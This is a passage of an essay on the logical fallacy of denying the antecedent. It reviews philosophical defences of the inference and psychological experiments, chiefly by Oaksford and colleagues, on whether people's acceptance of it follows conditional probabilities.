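The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Logical Fallacies as Informational Shortcuts* (2009), defends the inference as a way of saving effort. Someone who denies the antecedent reasons as though Q never happens without P, or happens too rarely to matter. If r is zero, the conclusion is certain. Otherwise, anyone who treats it as certain overstates its probability by r. Floridi regards the inference as a bet that may turn out wrong but is often worth making because it requires less information.

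In one of his examples, a teacher tells a student that she will fail the test if she doesn't study enough. The student decides to study and concludes that she will pass. She doesn't know how many hard-working students fail, but if most of them pass, her conclusion is a good bet.

Godden and Zenker accept that the inference can work as a rule of thumb in some domains. They object that Floridi leaves it unclear whether we are right to ignore r or right to assume that it is small. How small r must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An r of 0.05 is fine for someone deciding whether to call a taxi, but perhaps not for a doctor ruling out a dangerous disease because its most common cause is absent.

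Floridi thinks the inference is a disaster for anyone trying to win an argument, since an opponent can easily produce counterexamples. Stone finds this view puzzling and cites philosophers who have used the inference, including James Rachels. In 1990 Rachels argued that Darwinism undermines the idea that human beings have a special dignity. Defenders of that idea had relied on the claims that God made humans in his image and that only humans are rational, and Rachels argued that Darwinism gives us reason to doubt both. Stone also quotes him as saying that there are good Darwinian reasons to think no other support is likely to turn up. This claim that r is low makes his argument much better, but it is an extra premise, which he stated explicitly.

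### Does r go without saying?

A reviewer raised an obvious objection with Godden and Zenker. Everyday arguments often leave out premises, and nobody faults "Socrates is a man, therefore he is mortal" for doing so. Why should someone who denies the antecedent have to state every premise they rely on?

They answer that the problem is what the argument omits. A speaker can leave out that men are mortal because both sides already accept it. But the chance that Q comes about without P is often in dispute, and then the speaker has omitted the main reason for the conclusion. They therefore recommend that we keep treating the inference as a fallacy and not rely on it by default.

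The answer works well for capital punishment, since many supporters would deny the omitted claim that retribution can't justify it. It works less well for the match, since "nobody struck it, so it didn't light" omits only the claim that matches don't light themselves, which any listener would grant. Godden and Zenker allow for such shared knowledge but think it isn't the usual case, and they don't count how often people use the inference when r is in dispute.

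The reviewer also suggested that people are sensitive to the unstated facts that such arguments depend on. Godden and Zenker consider the evidence inconclusive. They accept that people often deny the antecedent sensibly when the conditional is a promise or a threat, but point out that those people may be following conversational cues rather than estimating r.

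## Whether people follow the probabilities

Denying the antecedent has a strength of 1 − r, so a reasonable person would accept it readily when Q seldom happens without P and hesitate when Q often does. Oaksford, Chater and Larkin (2000), in *Probabilities and Polarity Biases in Conditional Inference*, proposed that people do roughly this. On their view, people in reasoning experiments judge how probable the conclusion is given the second premise and endorse the inference in proportion to that probability, rather than trying to apply logic and failing.

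### The model

The model needs only three numbers, which are a = Pr(P), b = Pr(Q) and the exception rate e. Together they fix the probability of every combination of P and Q:

| | Q | not-Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | a(1 − e) | ae | a |
| not-P | b − a(1 − e) | 1 − b − ae | 1 − a |
| Total | b | 1 − b | 1 |

The exception rate divides the top row. The bottom row contains whatever is left, since the columns must add up to b and 1 − b. Someone who denies the antecedent already knows that P is false, so only the bottom row matters. The probability of the conclusion is the not-Q cell divided by the total for that row:

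Pr(not-Q | not-P) = (1 − b − ae) / (1 − a)

This is 1 − r in other terms. On the first island, 40 percent of the birds are ravens, 60 percent are black and the rule has no exceptions. The formula gives (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.4), or two thirds, as before. It also shows that if a and e stay the same, the inference gets stronger as Q gets rarer, so people who follow the probabilities should be more willing to conclude "not Q" when Q is rare.

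### The puzzle about "not"

Oaksford and colleagues wanted to explain an odd result. Psychologists had often tested the four inferences with "not" added to one or both halves of the conditional. Take "if the letter is A, the number is 2". Someone who denies the antecedent reaches a negative conclusion, that the number is not 2. With "if the letter is A, the number is not 2", the same inference leads to an affirmative conclusion, that the number is 2. Both inferences are invalid, but people don't treat them alike. Across seven earlier studies, Oaksford and colleagues found that an average of 59.86 percent of participants accepted the inference when its conclusion was negative and 38.64 percent when it was affirmative. (Their introduction gives higher figures, 69.83 and 45.74 percent, with a similar gap.)

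They answer that "not Q" usually names a large class. If we hear that Johnny didn't serve coffee, we assume he served some other drink, and most drinks are not coffee. Similarly, a number is more likely to be something other than 2 than to be 2. People who seem to prefer negative conclusions may be choosing them because they are probable.

Evans and colleagues suggested in 1995 that people prefer negative conclusions when denying the antecedent because of double negation. Denying "the number is not 2" gives "the number is not not 2", and some people may not infer "the number is 2" from that. Oaksford and colleagues reply that people also prefer negative conclusions when they affirm the consequent, which involves no double negation. This is good evidence that double negation doesn't explain the whole preference. It could still explain part of it, because the gap between negative and affirmative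 conclusions was 21 points for denying the antecedent and only 12 for affirming the consequent.

### Three experiments

To test their answer, Oaksford and colleagues stopped varying the negations and varied the probabilities instead.

In the first experiment, 30 students read about a machine that prints coloured shapes on cards. The quality controllers suspect a fault, such as that all the triangles are blue. One of them picks a card from a bin that isn't for triangles and predicts that it won't be blue. Students rated how likely he was to be right, from 1 to 7. Based on the card counts they had read, he had an 80 percent chance of being right, and their mean rating was 4.57. For a rule about red circles, where most of the other shapes were red too, the chance was 40 percent and the mean rating was 3.50. For a rule about yellow squares, the figures were 50 percent and 4.07. Across these three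 rules, the mean ratings rose with the probabilities. A fourth rule contradicted its own card counts, so it is hard to say what students should have answered.

The second experiment, with 25 students, used ordinary "if" sentences and left no room for exceptions. For example, 10 cards in 1,000 have an S on the front, and all 10 have a 5 on the back. The other 990 have a W on the front; 10 of them have a 5 on the back and 980 have an 8. The rule is "if S, then 5". If a card does not have an S, the probability that it does not have a 5 is 980/990, or about 0.99. Students rated each inference from −5 (very sure that they could not draw the conclusion) to +5 (very sure that they could).

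| Rule | Pr(P) | Pr(Q) | Probability of the conclusion | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If S, then 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 1.88 |
| If J, then 9 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.44 |
| If D, then 4 | 0.99 | 0.991 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| If A, then 2 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.10 | −0.72 |

The ratings go in the right direction, since they are positive for the two probable conclusions and negative for the two improbable ones. Impressively, students distinguished the last two rules, which differ in only 8 cards out of 1,000. But the ratings vary far too little. Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, they run from 0.43 to 0.69, while the probabilities run from 0.01 to 0.99.

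For the rule about S and 5, the conclusion of modus ponens has a probability of 1, hardly more than the 0.99 for denying the antecedent. Yet the same students gave modus ponens a mean rating of 3.76, twice the 1.88 for denying the antecedent. Something other than the probability of the conclusion must have made the valid inference look better.

In the third experiment, 20 students were given rules with everyday content, such as "if an animal is a chipmunk, then it has fur", and no information about probabilities. For denying the antecedent, the mean rating was 1.03 for probable conclusions and 0.50 for improbable ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). The difference became significant when Oaksford and colleagues left out one rule, "if a person is a politician, then they are privately educated", but this is weak evidence because they dropped the rule after seeing the results.

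The politician rule also looks like a fair test. Students later estimated how common politicians and privately educated people were, and made similar estimates for a rule about bowling. Their average estimates across the two rules were about 0.07 for Pr(P) and 0.10 for Pr(Q). With these estimates, the probability of "not Q" given "not P" is at least 0.89, whatever the exception rate. But the mean rating for the two rules was 0.10, almost exactly neutral.

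### How good is the fit?

Oaksford and colleagues also fitted the model to each student's ratings. The average R² was about 0.93 in all three experiments, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For each rule, they calculated e from the student's rating of modus ponens, then chose the values of a and b that came closest to the other three ratings. The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because two adjustable numbers can easily fit three data points.

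They acknowledged this problem and tried a stricter check, estimating the numbers from half of the students and using them to predict the other half's average ratings. The average R² was 0.96 in the first two experiments and 0.84 in the third. This shows that the two halves answered alike and that the model can describe their answers, but not that either half was using probabilities.

A better test is whether the fitted probabilities match the ones students had read or believed, and they mostly don't. In the first experiment, students read that about 17 percent of the cards were triangles, but the average fitted value was 43 percent. In the second, the fitted values for the two rules with a Pr(P) of 0.01 were about 0.3, though they were at least higher for the rules where P was common. In the third, the fitted values rose with the student's own estimates for nine students, had no relation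 to them for seven, and fell as the estimates rose for four.

Oaksford and colleagues reply that people use their knowledge that donkeys are stubborn on a farm, where donkeys are common, and have little use for it in a kitchen. Someone who has to reason about P may therefore assume that P is more likely than usual. This is plausible, but it means we can't predict people's answers from the probabilities they know.

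It is easier to defend the more modest claim that people follow the probabilities qualitatively. *Précis of Bayesian Rationality* (Oaksford and Chater, 2009) describes the probabilistic reasoning in everyday thought as "primarily qualitative, rather than numerical", and does not present its approach as a theory of mental processes. The experiments do suggest that people's judgments tend to go in the direction the probabilities predict, but rival theories often predict the same direction.

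### Thinking of another cause

In *Conditional reasoning and causation*, Cummins, Lubart and colleagues (1991) found that people deny the antecedent of a causal conditional more readily when few other causes could produce the effect. Hardly anything but heat melts butter, for example, so it is natural to conclude that unheated butter will stay solid. But a window can break in many ways, so the fact that nobody threw a rock at it is a poor reason to think it is intact.

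Examples matter even in mathematics, where a single counterexample refutes a general claim. *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (Braithwaite and Rafferty, 2025) concludes that deductive reasoning in mathematics is partly a subject-specific skill, because people rely on the examples they know.

The main rival to the probabilistic account is the theory of mental models, which holds that people reason by picturing possibilities. As Oaksford and Chater (2003) describe it, someone who hears "if P then Q" first pictures P and Q together and makes a mental note that there may be other possibilities. If they never work out what these are, they may deny the antecedent. If they think of a case of Q without P, however rare, they should reject the inference.

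The two accounts make different predictions when another cause exists but is rare. In an experiment published in 2005, 120 students in Montreal read rules such as "if a dog has fleas, then it will scratch constantly", where one cause is much more familiar than the others. Half of them rated how probable each conclusion was, and their ratings for denying the antecedent averaged 70 percent of the maximum. The other half judged whether each conclusion was certain, and said yes for denying the antecedent 29 percent of the time. Modus tollens had almost the same average probability rating, 72 percent, but students called its conclusion certain half of the time, so acceptance was not simply proportional to rated probability. Acceptance was close to the share of students in the first group who gave the highest possible rating, which was 33 percent for denying the antecedent and 45 percent for modus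 tollens.

These students were right to be strict, since a conclusion with a probability of 0.7 is not certain. The results mainly show that acceptance rates depend heavily on which question people are asked, so asking them what must follow is a poor way to find out what they would bet on.

But people may also misjudge the probability itself. A companion experiment described a club where one token in ten has a star, which gets the customer in at half price. When this was the only discount, students estimated on average that a customer without a star had a 95 percent chance of paying full price. When customers also got a scratch card that won the same discount one time in twenty, the average estimate fell to 63 percent, though the correct answer was 95 percent.

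### A different probability

Perhaps people in such cases are estimating something else. Verschueren and Schaeken (2005) tested this in *Denial inferences* with 20 everyday conditionals about causes. One group of students rated how often the cause had come before the effect when the effect occurred, which is Pr(P | Q). Another group rated how often the effect was absent when the cause was, which is the model's quantity, Pr(not-Q | not-P). A third group of 77 students then solved the inferences. Pr(P | Q) predicted how often they denied the antecedent much better than Pr(not-Q | not-P) did. With the other rating held constant, the correlation with acceptance was 0.81 for Pr(P | Q) and 0.35 for Pr(not-Q | not-P).

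This isn't conclusive. Questions with two negatives are confusing, so the ratings of Pr(not-Q | not-P) may have been less accurate, which would make them worse predictors even if people do use that probability.

Still, the result would help explain the estimates about the club. With the scratch card, 14.5 percent of customers get the discount and 10 percent have a star, so Pr(P | Q) is 69 percent. That figure is much closer to the students' 63 percent than the correct answer is, although some students may have answered 50 percent because they couldn't tell.

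The two probabilities differ most when Q is rare. On the first island, both are two thirds. If another 900 gulls arrive, ravens still make up two thirds of the black birds, but 98 percent of the non-ravens are not black. Someone who relies on Pr(P | Q) and learns that a bird isn't a raven will be much too cautious about concluding that it isn't black.

Other researchers have tried to describe people's causal knowledge in more detail. In *Causal Conditional Reasoning and Conditional Likelihood*, Fernbach and Darlow (2010) argue that people don't just count alternative causes but also judge how likely the causes and effects are in the situation as a whole. That makes sense, since one common alternative can matter more than several rare ones. Fernbach and Erb (2013) developed and tested a theory of this kind for modus ponens and affirming the consequent, so their work bears only indirectly on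 denying the antecedent.

No account has clearly outperformed the others. *If There Are Exceptions, It Is Still a Rule* (Geiger, 2007) tested several probabilistic theories against each other. Its first experiment on inference supported Oaksford and Chater's theory, but the results didn't fit any of the theories when participants had to learn the frequencies or reasoned about everyday conditionals.

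### Learning the probabilities by looking

Vance and Oaksford (2021), in *Explaining the Implicit Negations Effect in Conditional Inference*, found clearer evidence that probabilities matter. In one version of their third experiment, participants looked at 8 red circles, 2 yellow circles and 20 blue triangles and squares, one at a time. They then reasoned with the rule "if it is red, then it is a circle". Of the 22 shapes that were not red, only the 2 yellow ones were circles, so a shape that was not red was 91 percent likely not to be a circle.

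The 168 participants had to choose between a conclusion and its opposite. When the second premise simply denied P, as in "not red", 93 percent denied the antecedent. When it named the misleading alternative, as in "yellow", only 55 percent did. This drop disappeared when participants had learned that Q never occurred with the alternative, and the figures were then 92 and 96 percent. That result counts against earlier theories in which the missing word "not" causes this sort of drop.

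Participants could have ignored the rule and relied on what they had just seen. Vance and Oaksford answer that this objection begs the question, because on their account people reason with conditionals by using the probabilities they know. They are right that using such knowledge doesn't count against their theory. But if people would have given the same answers without the rule, we learn little from the experiment about how they understand "if".

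The rule itself seems to have had some effect. When the premise named the misleading alternative, 55 percent of participants drew the conclusion, although the frequencies they remembered seeing gave it an average probability of only 26 percent. In *Probabilistic Conditional Reasoning*, Singmann, Klauer and Beller propose a model that allows for such an effect, in which people combine what they know about the content with a separate contribution from the form of the argument.

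### What the speaker implied or what the hearer knows

Even if acceptance followed 1 − r perfectly, that would not show where people's estimates of r came from. People would expect from experience that unheated butter stays solid, even if nobody had said anything about it. But a child who hears "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars" may have little evidence except the parent's words. If the child takes the parent to mean "only if you mow it", r falls almost to zero. A child who follows the probabilities will then give the same answer as one who has only worked out what the parent meant.

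In many cases, hearers rely both on their knowledge of which causes are plausible and on their reasoning about why the speaker chose a conditional. *A probabilistic model of communication with conditionals* therefore combines the two. For example, when a mechanic says, "If the battery is dead, the car won't start," the driver may know something about other faults and also expect the mechanic to mention any likely ones.

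To separate the two, researchers could ask people how likely Q is without P, both before and after someone states the conditional. A change would show that the conditional made a difference, but not why. The hearer might have worked out that the speaker meant "only if", or might wrongly think that every conditional can be reversed. To find out which, researchers could use a speaker who plainly doesn't know what else leads to Q. Hearers who were working out what the speaker meant should then become less willing to deny the antecedent, while those who reverse every conditional should be as willing as before.
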